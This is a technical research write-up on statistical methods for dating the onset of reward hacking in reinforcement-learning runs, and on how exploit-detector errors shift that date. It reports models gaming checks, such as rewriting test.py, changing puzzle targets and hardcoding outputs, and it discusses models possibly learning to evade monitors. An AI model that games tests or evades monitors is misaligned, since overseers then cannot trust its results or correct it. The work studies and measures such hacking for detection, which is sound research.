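*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a general lower bound of e^h steps on the average time to a false alarm, or about 3,000 steps for h = 8. The actual average here is eight times higher, mainly because the sum moves in large jumps and tends to overshoot the alarm level.

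Making false alarms ten times rarer means raising h by about 2.3. After a jump to 2%, the average score is 3.29 per batch, so this increase delays detection by only 0.7 of a step. With 64 rollouts per batch, the average score would be a quarter as large, and the same increase would add almost three steps.

The simple rules from the previous section do worse than CUSUM on this problem. Using the first crossing of 2% detects the jump in 2.5 steps on average, about as fast as CUSUM with h = 6, but gives a false onset in 33% of unchanged runs instead of 8%. Requiring three crossings in a row almost never gives a false onset, but takes about 24 steps to detect the jump because a batch with a true rate of 2% reaches the threshold only 41% of the time. CUSUM with h near 17 would match that rule's false-alarm rate and detect the jump in about six steps.

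This advantage has a theoretical basis. Among all rules with the same average time to a false alarm, Page's rule has the smallest worst-case average delay. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) attributes this result to Moustakides. But the proof assumes an abrupt change between two known distributions.

### A threshold inside the test

When the hack rate rises gradually, the sum tends to climb once the rate passes the level at which the average score is zero. For assumed rates of 0.5% and 2%, that level is 1.08%. The two assumed rates therefore set an implicit threshold on the hack rate.

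| Assumed rates before and after | Rate at which the average score is zero | Step at which the invented run passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.04% | 54 |
| 0.5% and 2% | 1.08% | 87 |
| 0.5% and 10% | 3.2% | 99 |

With the middle pair, the test would date the change to around step 87, almost 50 steps after the log-odds began to climb. The first pair gives a date closer to the start of the climb, but at a rate of 0.04%, only about one in ten batches of 256 contains a hack, so the alarm would be delayed while evidence accumulated. CUSUM is a better alarm than a threshold rule, but its date for a gradual change depends on the pair chosen, much as a threshold rule's date depends on the threshold.

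The false-alarm rates in the earlier table are also correct only if rollouts are independent. With h = 8, a single batch with nine hacks can set off the alarm even when the sum starts at zero. If hacks cluster by problem as in the previous section's example (16 rollouts per problem and a correlation of 0.3), a single problem produces nine or more hacks in about 2.6% of batches, even if the average rate stays at 0.5%. More than 99% of 200-step runs with no change in the hack rate would then give a false alarm, instead of 0.8%. The score should use a distribution that allows for clustering, or h should be set by replaying the schedule of problems with a frozen model.

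### Penalised segmentation

For a finished run, the standard approach is to divide the series into segments, each with its own constant rate. More segments always fit better, so every changepoint carries a penalty β. The best division is the one that minimises

total misfit of the segments + β × number of changepoints.

A common measure of misfit is minus twice the log-likelihood. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced a fast exact search called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). It works through the series from the first observation to the last:

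1. At each step s, consider every earlier step t as the possible last changepoint.
2. Add the best cost already found for the data up to t, the misfit of a single segment from t+1 to s, and β.
3. Record the t with the lowest total.
4. Discard any t that is already so costly that it can never be the best last changepoint for a longer series.

At the end, tracing back through the recorded steps gives the changepoints. Discarding candidates makes PELT fast on long series without changing the result. A log of 200 steps has only 20,100 possible segments, so speed hardly matters and a slower exact search would work too.

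The penalty matters much more. Suppose that ten batches of 256 rollouts contain 6 hacks in the first five batches and 26 in the last five. Replacing one constant rate of 1.25% with separate rates of 0.47% and 2.03% lowers the misfit by 13.6. A changepoint adds two unknowns, its position and the new rate. The Akaike criterion sets β at 2 per added unknown, here 4, which is low enough to accept the split. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets it at ln n per added unknown, where n is the number of observations. If each batch counts as an observation, n is 10 and β is 4.6, which is also low enough. If each rollout does, n is 2,560 and β is 15.7, which is too high to accept the split even though the data are the same.

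The result also depends on the minimum segment length and can depend on the search method. A minimum segment length stops the search from treating a short burst as a segment, much as a persistence rule does, but it also rules out changes close to either end of the run. On a series of North Atlantic wave heights, Killick and colleagues found 17 changepoints with PELT and 6 with binary segmentation, an approximate method that repeatedly splits the series in two. In simulations with abrupt changes, they counted a changepoint as correctly located if it fell within 10 time points of the true one.

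One way to handle the penalty β is to try many values. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the changepoint problem for a whole range of β. A change detected across a wide range of β is much better supported than one detected at a single value.

### A step fitted to a smooth curve

Suppose a researcher fits a single abrupt change to a hack rate that rises smoothly from 0% to 100%. If the fit minimizes squared error, each step belongs to the segment whose average is closer to the hack rate at that step, so the best split is where the curve crosses the midpoint between the two averages. If the curve is a symmetric S centered in the series, that midpoint is 50%, and the changepoint is the same as t50.

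The invented run is not centred, since its t50 is step 133 of 200, but the estimated changepoint is still close to t50. Squared error puts the change at about step 131 and a binomial likelihood at about step 128, both some 90 steps after the log-odds started to climb. The estimate also depends on when training stopped. If the run continued well past step 200, the longer stretch of near-total hacking would raise the later average and shift the split slightly.

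With several changepoints allowed, the fit is a staircase that follows the curve. A rough calculation for the invented run gives about 15 changes under BIC, with β = 10.6, and about 20 under the Akaike criterion. None of them marks a distinct event, so the researcher still has to decide which one counts as the onset. The first would mark when hacks become frequent enough to detect, and the largest would again lie near t50.

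Correlated noise can create changes even when the true rate is flat on average. Standard segmentation treats the observations within a segment as independent. If each deviation from the average instead carries over to the next step with a correlation of φ, the variance of a long segment's average is larger by a factor of

(1 + φ) / (1 − φ).

With φ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so a chance improvement in fit that would be 5 with independent noise becomes about 15, which exceeds the BIC penalty of 10.6. Training produces such correlation when an update rewards a chance excess of hacks, or when similar problems come one after another. Smoothing adds more correlation. After a ten-step moving average, the corresponding factor is about 10, so a researcher should run changepoint detection on the raw counts.

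Killick and colleagues also show how to use PELT with an autoregressive model, in which each value depends partly on earlier ones. Such a model accounts for noise that drifts, but it can also fit a slow, real rise as if it were drift. Whether a rise is classed as noise or as a real change then depends on the model.

### Bayesian online detection

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm that keeps a probability for every possible age of the current regime, meaning the number of steps since the last change. When a new batch arrives, the algorithm calculates how probable the batch's hack count is for each age, using only the data since the supposed change, and multiplies the old probability of that age by the result. It then splits each product between the next age, in case the regime continues, and age zero, in case a new regime is starting. Finally,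 it rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

The simplest version assumes a change is equally likely at every step, with prior probability 1/λ. Adams and MacKay set λ to 250 for measurements from a drilled well and for daily stock returns, and to 1,000 for weekly counts of coal-mining disasters. The user also needs a prior for the rate after a change.

To see how much these choices matter, suppose the hack rate has been steady for 50 steps, with 64 hacks in 12,800 rollouts, and the next three batches contain six hacks each. The table gives the approximate probability that the rate has changed since those 50 steps.

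| Prior for the new rate | λ | After one batch | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 250 | 0.8% | 25% | 93% |
| All rates equally likely | 1,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 76% |
| Low rates favoured, mean of 2% | 250 | 10% | 83% | over 99% |

An alarm set at a probability of 50% sounds at the second or third batch, depending on the prior. The difference is only one batch because the change in this example is abrupt and large. With slower growth, each batch adds less evidence, so the prior matters for longer.

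The output of Adams and MacKay's algorithm is easier to interpret than a CUSUM score, because it gives a probability and does not require a single rate for the new regime. Gradual growth is a problem, though, because the algorithm assumes that the data within a regime share one distribution, with parameters unrelated to those of the previous regime. A steadily climbing hack rate has no such regimes, so the algorithm keeps finding new ones. It also estimates the time since the latest change, whereas an onset is the first change, so the user has to record the first convincing alarm and define "convincing". A model that allows a trend within each regime would handle gradual growth better. *Bagel* (2026), a recent step in that direction, presents a fast Bayesian online detector for linear models.

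### A broken line in log-odds

The most direct way to look for the start of growth is to model it. A broken-line model keeps the log-odds of hacking at a constant value a until step τ and then lets them rise by b per step:

z = a up to step τ, and z = a + b(t − τ) afterwards.

To fit the changepoint model, a researcher takes one candidate τ, finds the a and b that make the observed hack counts most probable, and records the log-likelihood. Repeating this for every candidate τ gives a curve that peaks at the best estimate. The values of τ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak form an approximate 95% interval. The fit should use the hack counts rather than the observed log-odds, because a batch without hacks has log-odds of minus infinity.

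In the invented run, this model has exactly the right form but dates the change poorly. With hack counts close to their expected values, the 95% interval runs from the start of the run to about step 54. The growth is easy to measure because later batches contain many hacks. The fit dates the change by extending the growth line back to where it meets the baseline, but the baseline is hard to estimate because only about one hack is likely in the first 40 steps.

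With ten times as many rollouts, the interval would shrink to about steps 33 to 45. Measuring the baseline before training would take less compute. At a hack rate of 0.01%, a thousand problems with 1,024 rollouts each, the number that Deng and colleagues used, would yield about 100 hacks. That would be enough to date the break to within about three steps, provided that the rate stayed at its starting value until the break.

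Whether a run shows a break also depends on the growth law the researcher assumes. If hacking grows logistically from the first step, the log-odds form a straight line. Under the first section's GRPO law with large groups, they rise by about 1.4 in the first 50 steps and 5.5 in the next 50, so a broken-line fit would find a bend even though a single equation governs the whole run. On the scale s, where that law gives a straight line, logistic growth would appear to bend. Fitting a broken line replaces the choice of a threshold with an assumption about how hacking grows. That is an improvement if the researcher can check the assumption, but low hack rates provide little data to check it.

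### Changepoints in real training logs

Two keyword searches of preprints posted since January 2025 found no use of a formal changepoint method to date the onset of reward hacking, though they could easily have missed one. The published onset rules discussed so far either use a threshold, as in the t50 of Deng and colleagues, or have a language-model agent search the log, as in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One monitoring method in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is to perturb a model's outputs during training and test whether the evaluator responds to irrelevant features. This can reveal what the model is exploiting, but dating when the exploitation began is a separate problem.

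In reinforcement learning, changepoint detection is usually used to detect changes in the environment, as in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023). When an exploit emerges, however, the model changes while the environment and its loophole stay fixed.

Some monitoring software does something close to changepoint detection. After a warm-up period, which lasts 50 steps by default, rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* calculates the variance of the reward over 20 steps and freezes it as a baseline. It then warns when the variance exceeds three times the baseline. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance cannot exceed 0.25, so it can never triple if between about 9% and 91% of rollouts earn the reward during the baseline period. In the invented run about 18% do, so the warning would never appear, even after hacking took over. rlwatch also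 has an optional test for two clusters of rewards, but rewards of 0 and 1 form two clusters with or without hacking.

The clearest recent use of PELT on a training series is in *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026), which tracks a different quantity. Rahbar studied Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, Rahbar trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information from the model's layers, and measured how abruptly their accuracy rose from one layer to the next. This "ignition index" is high when accuracy jumps within a few layers. Rahbar applied PELT to the index values from 19 checkpoints, with a minimum segment of three checkpoints. In the 410-million-parameter model, PELT found a change at training step 256, where the average index rose from 39.57 to 66.02. It found no change in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

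The checkpoints are at step 0, at powers of two up to 512, and then at widening intervals up to step 143,000. If PELT receives only the list of values, it treats the checkpoints as equally spaced. Step 256 is the tenth of the 19 checkpoints, so it falls in the middle of the list even though it is less than 0.2% of the way through training. More generally, the choice of axis affects which changes in training look sudden. Hong and Hong (2025) observe in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that earlier studies often reported abrupt transitions only after putting compute or training steps on a logarithmic scale.

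One extreme value also accounts for most of the reported increase. The index peaks near 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar considers a likely artefact of the curve fitting. If the later segment consists of the ten checkpoints from step 256 onwards, removing that value lowers the segment's average from 66 to about 40, the same as before the change. PELT cannot isolate a single outlier because its minimum segment length is three, so the outlier raises the average of the whole segment. A single step up also describes the trajectory badly, because the index rose sharply at step 256 but later fell to between 10 and 30, below where it started.

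The negative result is also hard to interpret. In the larger model, the index lay between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and was close to zero from step 4,000 onwards, a bigger shift than the one PELT detected in the smaller model. Rahbar gives no penalty or measure of misfit for either analysis, and a penalty suited to one series may be far too high or too low for a noisier one. Nineteen points can show a rise between steps 128 and 256, but dating a lasting change would take more checkpoints around that interval, repeated measurements at each one, and a result that holds across a range of penalties and without the point at step 1,000.

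## How do the exploit detector's errors change the onset?

Threshold rules and changepoint methods work on the exploit detector's labels. If the detector misses half of the hacks or flags harmless rollouts, even a perfect onset rule gives the wrong step, and larger batches only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. Measuring how often a detector errs requires first deciding what it should flag.

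### What counts as a hack

A model can try an exploit and fail, or solve the task and tamper with the tests anyway. Studies differ on whether to count these cases. Deng and colleagues apply a broad rule to one of their two loopholes and a strict rule to the other.

The same exploit can also take many forms. In *Steering RL Training*, some of the models' test functions returned immediately, some printed values, some checked only the easy examples from the problem statement, and some called a home-made assertEqual that never raised an error. A detector that searches for print statements would miss the forms that don't print.

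Comparing the training tests with hidden tests catches an exploit in any form, but it also catches honest mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from models that could see a few of the tests. One model, asked for the largest proper divisor of a number, wrote a function that always returns 1, because both visible tests expected 1. A comment in its code mentions overriding the implementation to make the test pass. On another problem, a model wrote a sensible sorting algorithm but failed to set the first element to 1. Both programs pass the visible tests and fail to solve the general problem, but *Countdown-Code* counts only the divisor function as a hack.

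To separate such cases, the team used a language model, gpt-5-nano, as a judge and compared its labels with those of human annotators. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, raw agreement for one coding model was 75% after supervised fine-tuning and 96% after reinforcement learning. These figures don't give the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The annotators may also have used more than two labels, because for another model the team reports 75% agreement and a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.70. With only two labels, 75% agreement allows a kappa of at most about 0.53.

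Khalifa and colleagues also calculate the HumanEval hack rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests. They argue that a failing solution gives no evidence of how a model earns reward. In the invented run from the earlier sections, using this denominator would move the 50% crossing from step 133 to step 118.

### Labels from arithmetic

The main Countdown-Code experiments don't need a judge. The model gets several numbers and a target, and must use each number once in an arithmetic expression that equals the target. It returns solution.py, which contains the numbers, the target and the expression, and test.py, which contains the function that checks them. The proxy reward is 1 if test.py returns True. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A rollout is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

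This is close to an error-free detector, though the definition leaves out models that disable the test and also solve the puzzle. Rounding could also cause a few false positives, because the original test.py accepts a difference of up to 0.00001, while the published formula for the true reward requires exact equality. For example, the expression 8/(3−8/3), which uses the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, equals 24, but Python evaluates it as 23.99999999999999. If the code follows the formula literally, this honest solution counts as a hack.

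With exact labels, we can measure how much a narrower detector would miss. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reached a hack rate of about 60%, and every hack changed the target in solution.py to a number the model could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began to hack only after fine-tuning on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were hacks. After reinforcement learning, it hacked in 96% of its answers, almost always by rewriting test.py.

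A detector that monitored only test.py would therefore report about 96% for the larger model and 0% for the smaller one. Its sensitivity would range from nearly perfect to zero depending on the model, even though the task and loopholes were the same.

The team also varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 fine-tuning examples. In all three models tested, hacking started later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%. Detector errors can hardly explain the later onset at 5%, because the labels come from arithmetic. But a weaker detector might have missed some onsets. In the 5% condition, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hack rate of about 19%. A detector with 80% sensitivity and no false positives would have measured about 15%, so a threshold of 17%, for example, would have given no onset.

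### From the observed rate to the true rate

For a detector with known error rates, the shift in onset follows from a short formula. Let p be the true hack rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. A flagged rollout is either a hack that the detector caught, with probability Se × p, or another rollout that it flagged by mistake, with probability (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). The expected observed rate is the sum:

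H = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

As p goes from 0 to 1, H moves in a straight line from 1 − Sp to Se. For any threshold τ between those two values, solving for p gives the true rate at which the observed rate crosses it:

p = (τ + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this inversion in 1978 to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it the same way.

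A detector that catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of other rollouts will flag 50% of all rollouts when the true hack rate is (0.50 − 0.01)/0.79 = 62%, and 2% when the true rate is 0.01/0.79 = 1.3%. The table gives the true rate at which the flagged rate crosses each threshold for four detectors, with the corresponding step of the invented run in brackets. Sampling noise would add some crossings by chance.

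| Detector | 2% threshold | 10% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2% (step 94) | 10% (step 111) | 50% (step 133) |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 99% | 1.3% (step 89) | 11% (step 112) | 62% (step 138) |
| Sensitivity 40%, specificity 99% | 2.6% (step 96) | 23% (step 121) | never |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | crossed at the start | 6.7% (step 106) | 60% (step 137) |

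If the detector catches only 40% of hacks, the observed rate can't exceed 40% even when every rollout is a hack, so a study with a 50% cut-off would count every such run as clean. If the detector also flags 5% of clean rollouts, the observed rate starts at about 5%, and a first batch of 256 rollouts has about a 99% chance of crossing a 2% threshold before the model has learned anything.

A detector with 80% sensitivity (Se) and 99% specificity (Sp) puts the 2% onset five steps too early and the 50% onset five steps too late. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an observed rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 4.8% for this detector, and too low when the true rate is above it. The error changes direction because, as hacks become more common, there are more of them for the detector to miss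 and fewer other rollouts for it to flag by mistake.

The error is only five steps because the hack rate climbs steeply in the invented run. If it rose by 0.1 percentage points per step, the climb from 50% to 62% would delay the onset by 120 steps.

### False positives at low thresholds

The reliability of a low onset threshold depends almost entirely on the detector's specificity. The share of flags that are genuine is Se × p / H, where Se is sensitivity, p is the true exploit rate and H is the observed flag rate. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives this standard result for diagnostic tests. With 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about half of the flags are false when the observed flag rate reaches 2%. At a true exploit rate of 0.1%, about 13 out of 14 are false. If onset were defined as the first flagged rollout, false positives alone would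 place it in the first batch of 256 about 92% of the time.

Correcting for the false positives requires a very precise estimate of how common they are. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. In a separate validation study, the test gave the right result for 208 of 221 infected women and 31 of 32 uninfected ones. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the validation data.

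The same thing happens with hacks. Suppose a team checks 300 rollouts that are not hacks and finds that the detector wrongly flagged three. The estimated specificity is 99%, but the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. If sensitivity is 80%, the invented run could then cross a 2% threshold at any step from the first to about step 95.

The detector is easy to check on the untrained model. If hardly any of that model's rollouts are hacks, the fraction flagged at step 0 is roughly the false-positive rate. In *Steering RL Training*, the test-based detector flagged 0.09% of the untrained model's responses as hacks or attempts, so its specificity on those responses was at least about 99.9%. A model trained with the loophole closed is a better control, because its answers change during training without any reward for that exploit.

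### When sensitivity changes during training

Edwards and colleagues require validation data that carry over to the surveyed population, and in repeated surveys the data must still carry over each time. *From case counts to probability sampling*, which simulates a year of weekly infection surveys, relies on the Rogan–Gladen correction being unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics". A virus usually changes little in a few weeks, but each reinforcement learning update can change the form of the exploit. If training penalises flagged rollouts, it favours forms that the detector misses.

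A fall in the detector's sensitivity makes the onset appear later than it was. Suppose the detector has no false positives and catches 90% of hacks until step 110 of the invented run. Its sensitivity then falls steadily to 60% by step 130 as the model moves to a less obvious version of the exploit. The true rate reaches 50% at step 133, but the observed rate doesn't reach 50% until step 149. If sensitivity had stayed at 90%, the observed rate would have reached 50% at step 135.

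A rise in the detector's sensitivity can look like a sudden onset. Suppose the detector catches only 10% of hacks until step 139, and the model then switches to a form that the detector catches 95% of the time. The observed hack rate jumps from 7% to 65% in one step. Every threshold from 10% to 65% gives an onset at step 140, and a changepoint method would find a sharp break there. The date would look secure because the methods agree, but the break reflects a real change in the exploit's form, and two thirds of the rollouts were already hacks at step 139.

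*Steering RL Training* shows how different a judge's performance can be during training. Before training, the team tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge on held-out problems, where it identified hacks with 67% accuracy. During training its accuracy dropped to about 50%, although it still caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common hacks are. If sensitivity was at least 85% and accuracy was 50%, specificity must have been below 50%. The judge therefore flagged more than half of the harmless rollouts, and if this was already so at the first step, a 50% threshold applied to its labels would have been met there. (The team measured the hack rate with tests, so its own results don't have this problem.)

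In the runs that ended up hacking despite a monitor, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. The team suspected that the models were learning to evade the monitors, but thought there were too few runs to be sure. Accuracy can fall by that much without any evasion. A monitor that always catches 63% of hacks and clears 95% of other rollouts has an accuracy of 95% when there are no hacks and 79% when half of the rollouts are hacks. To detect evasion, a team has to track sensitivity, the share of hacks that the monitor catches.

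Reusing one estimate of the error rates for a whole run can make the correction worse than useless. If the actual values at some step are Se′ and Sp′ but the team corrects with Se and Sp, the corrected rate is wrong by

[(Se′ − Se)p + (Sp − Sp′)(1 − p)] / (Se + Sp − 1).

With an assumed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 99%, the corrected estimate rises by about 1.3 percentage points if the actual specificity falls to 98%. That more than doubles the estimate when the true hack rate is 1%. The correction divides by the assumed sensitivity plus the assumed specificity minus 1, so any given mismatch causes a larger error when this denominator is smaller.

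*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. When Mistral Large judged answers to MMLU-Pro biology questions, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Se + Sp − 1) was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could reverse their order with apparently high confidence. Two checkpoints of one run are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but checkpoints from before and after an exploit takes over differ in exactly the behaviour that the detector has to recognise.

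### Early hacks without suspicious reasoning

EleutherAI's study of early indicators (April 2026), the source of the "donor model" method described earlier, provides evidence that sensitivity can change as hacking spreads. EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on coding problems with deliberately flawed verifiers. It used supervised fine-tuning on example exploits, partly because this took fewer resources and gave a smoother learning curve than reinforcement learning. It then tested the model on different types of exploit. Each problem came with a hint about the verifier's flaw, and a solution counted as a hack if it passed the flawed verifier but failed a secure one.

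At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts produced two hacks, each of a different type. Four other types did not appear until checkpoint 25 or later. By checkpoint 25, the average hack rate was about 1.1% over all types, but about 0.1% for those four. A detector covering every type would therefore find the first hack at checkpoint 1, while one covering only those four would find it at checkpoint 25 or later.

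EleutherAI then searched the reasoning that preceded each hack for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Hack rate | Hacks examined | Share without such words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30% | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 192 | 16.7% |

EleutherAI says the early hacks looked accidental because ordinary reasoning happened to lead to code that exploited the flaw. The later ones looked deliberate. The figure for checkpoint 6 is based on only four hacks, but the fall from 35 of 56 to 32 of 192 is too large to be due to chance if the hacks are roughly independent.

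A detector that flagged only reasoning containing one of these words would have a sensitivity of about 38% at checkpoint 15 and 83% at checkpoint 44. The true hack rate grew about 15-fold between those checkpoints, but the observed rate would grow about 33-fold. If sensitivity rose steadily in between and the hack rate grew roughly exponentially, the observed rate would cross 2% near checkpoint 35 instead of 31. A detector that processed only the early part of the reasoning would put the onset later still, because even at checkpoint 44 the first suspicious word typically came 41% of the way through.

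Whether this delay is an error depends on the definition of a hack. If a hack requires intent, the early cases may not count, and the later date could be more accurate. If any reward for a wrong solution counts, the detector missed most of the hacks when an early warning would have been most useful. It's also unclear whether reinforcement learning would show the same pattern, because a penalty on suspicious reasoning could teach the model to leave the words out, and the detector's sensitivity would then fall as hacking spread.

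The same early hacks also made EleutherAI's own estimates of rare hack rates inaccurate. The estimation method starts the model with reasoning that leads towards an exploit, then adjusts for how unlikely the model was to write that reasoning itself. Because most early hacks arose without such reasoning, the method largely missed them. Its estimate was about 100,000 times too low at checkpoint 1 (three in a billion) and about four times too high at checkpoint 76.

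The trend in the estimates did better. From the first three checkpoints, it perfectly separated the cases where a type of exploit later exceeded a 10% hack rate from those where it did not. With only the first two, in about 90% of comparisons the trend was steeper for a case that later passed 10% than for one that did not. But EleutherAI chose the 10% cut-off arbitrarily and tried no others. Of the ten cases that stayed below it, eight came from control models that had never trained on exploits, which made the task easy. The other two were exploit types that stayed below 10% in the exploit-trained model, although another passage of the write-up implies that every type passed 10%.

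The labels near the cut-off are also uncertain. At the late checkpoints, EleutherAI sampled only three answers per problem, or about 46 for each of the four late types. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, so a type slightly above the cut-off could easily have been recorded below it.

### What hand-labelling would buy

If the team labels rollouts by hand at several steps, it doesn't have to assume that the error rates stay constant. In the example where sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the detector flags about 31% of rollouts at step 133. If the team labels 100 of the unflagged rollouts from that batch, about 30 will be hacks. The missed hacks make up about 0.69 × 0.30 = 21% of the batch, which brings the total share of hacks to 52%. The standard error is about 4 points, or one and a half steps at the speed of this run, whereas the detector alone would date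 the onset 16 steps late. The team should also check some flagged rollouts, since a real detector would have false positives too.

Checking the flags is better when the threshold is low. With 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the detector produces fewer than 300 flags in the first 94 steps of the invented run, and about 240 of them are false. If the team checks every flag and keeps only the confirmed hacks, the 2% onset moves from step 89 to step 96, two steps after the true crossing. The remaining two-step delay comes from hacks the detector missed.

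The detector's sensitivity early in training is much harder to measure. At a true hack rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 300 unflagged rollouts will usually contain no hacks, and finding none is still consistent with the detector missing hacks in up to 1% of rollouts. Hacks from later in training are plentiful, but if their form has changed, the sensitivity measured on them will be wrong for the early ones. Collecting early candidates with several different detectors, and labeling everything that any of them flags, can reveal forms that the main detector misses, though not forms that all of them miss.

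The best way to split a labelling budget between hacks and non-hacks depends on the threshold. Lee and colleagues' variance formula weights uncertainty about specificity by (1 − p)² and uncertainty about sensitivity by p², where p is the true rate of hacks. At a true rate of 2%, nearly all of the labels should therefore go to rollouts that are not hacks. Around 50%, the two uncertainties matter about equally, and more labels should go to the class that the judge gets wrong more often. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten examples of each class to find out which that is. In one of their examples, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity needs about 200 labelled examples to narrow the confidence interval to 10 percentage points. A team that wants the same precision at five separate checkpoints would need about 1,000.

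## What is lost when runs are sorted into hacked and clean?

Even if every label is right, a study that compares recipes has to reduce each run to something it can compare. Researchers often call a run *hacked* if its hack rate reaches a cut-off and *clean* if it doesn't, and then report the share of hacked runs as the probability that a run hacks. This per-run probability has no definite value until they state a cut-off c, a training horizon T and a summary of the hack rates up to T, such as the final, highest or average rate:

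P(hacked) = P(summary of H₁, …, H_T ≥ c).

Suppose ten runs of one recipe end with hack rates of 0, 1, 3, 4, 8, 15, 35, 62, 90 and 97%. A cut-off of 2% classes eight of them as hacked, a cut-off of 10% classes five, and a cut-off of 50% classes three. If instead seven runs end below 1% and three end above 90%, every cut-off from 1% to 90% classes three as hacked, so the choice hardly matters.

Readers could not tell these two recipes apart from the count at 50% alone. Adding the average final rate would not help much, since it is 31.5% for the first set and between 27% and 31% for the second. Only the individual rates show that one recipe produces runs with every degree of hacking, while runs from the other hack either almost never or almost always.

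### The horizon

If runs that start to hack never stop, the per-run probability at horizon T is the share of runs with an onset by step T, so it can only rise as training gets longer. Suppose every run of a recipe follows the growth curve of the invented run from the earlier sections, but when the climb begins depends on the seed. Suppose also that the step at which a run reaches 50% is normally distributed, with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 40.

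| Training stops at | Hacked at a 2% cut-off | Hacked at 10% | Hacked at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 39% | 24% | 11% |
| Step 150 | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| Step 200 | 99% | 96% | 89% |

All nine figures describe the same recipe. The cut-off matters a lot at step 100, when many runs are still climbing, and much less at step 200, when most have finished. Deng and colleagues predict the whole distribution of onset steps for a recipe, which would give the probability that a run's onset occurs by any given step before the last. At the last step, their convention mixes runs that crossed the cut-off with runs that never did.

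Wong and colleagues reduce the problem by training until any hacking has fully developed. In the part of their study where models learn to hack progressively, they also report the trained models' average hack rate on test problems, because a count of hacked runs would miss much of the difference.

Training until hacking stops increasing is not always feasible. When EleutherAI tried to elicit hacking in Qwen 3 models, the gap between the flawed verifier's reward and the secure verifier's grew in the run it shows, but about five times more slowly than the reward itself. No run that the team could feasibly study reached a high hack rate. Such a run might count as hacked under a low cut-off and clean under a high one, and a much longer run might exceed both. Many of the apparent hacks were also honest but buggy programs that incomplete tests let through, so a low cut-off could count bugs as hacking.

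*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a study of a training method meant to prevent reward hacking, gives a similar warning about its own clean runs. They lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and hacking might return with longer training. The study also notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A clean label can therefore mean that a model resisted the exploit, had too little time to find it, or was too weak to use it. The planted word that stood at 47.7% when training stopped would also be labelled clean under a 50% cut-off.

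### Final, highest or average

The final rate describes the model that training produced. The highest rate shows whether hacking ever became common, and the average rate shows how much of it training rewarded. The invented run ends with a hack rate above 99%, but its average over 200 steps is only 34% because most of the steps came before the rate rose. A 50% cut-off on the average would classify the run as clean.

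A temporary episode of hacking gives the opposite result. If a model doesn't hack for the first 100 steps, then hacks in 60% of rollouts for 40 steps and in 5% for the last 60, its final rate is 5%, its highest is 60% and its average is 13.5%. Only the highest rate makes this a hacked run at a 50% cut-off, but the average does too at a 10% cut-off.

The highest rate is also the most affected by noise. In the earlier example, where the model's true hack rate stays at 0.5%, a study that applied a 2% cut-off to the highest rate among 200 batches would report a 33% probability of hacking per run.

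### Scoring the run_tests() experiments

In the Qwen3-4B coding experiments of December 2025, which left the run_tests() loophole open, the team counted a run as hacked when hacks outnumbered correct solutions in a training step. It ran each setup with three different seeds and reported how many of the three runs hacked. It also measured each trained model's hack rate on 113 test problems, with ten attempts at each. For these tests, the team drew the evaluation function's name from a list of ten similar names, so a model could not hack just by having memorised the name run_tests().

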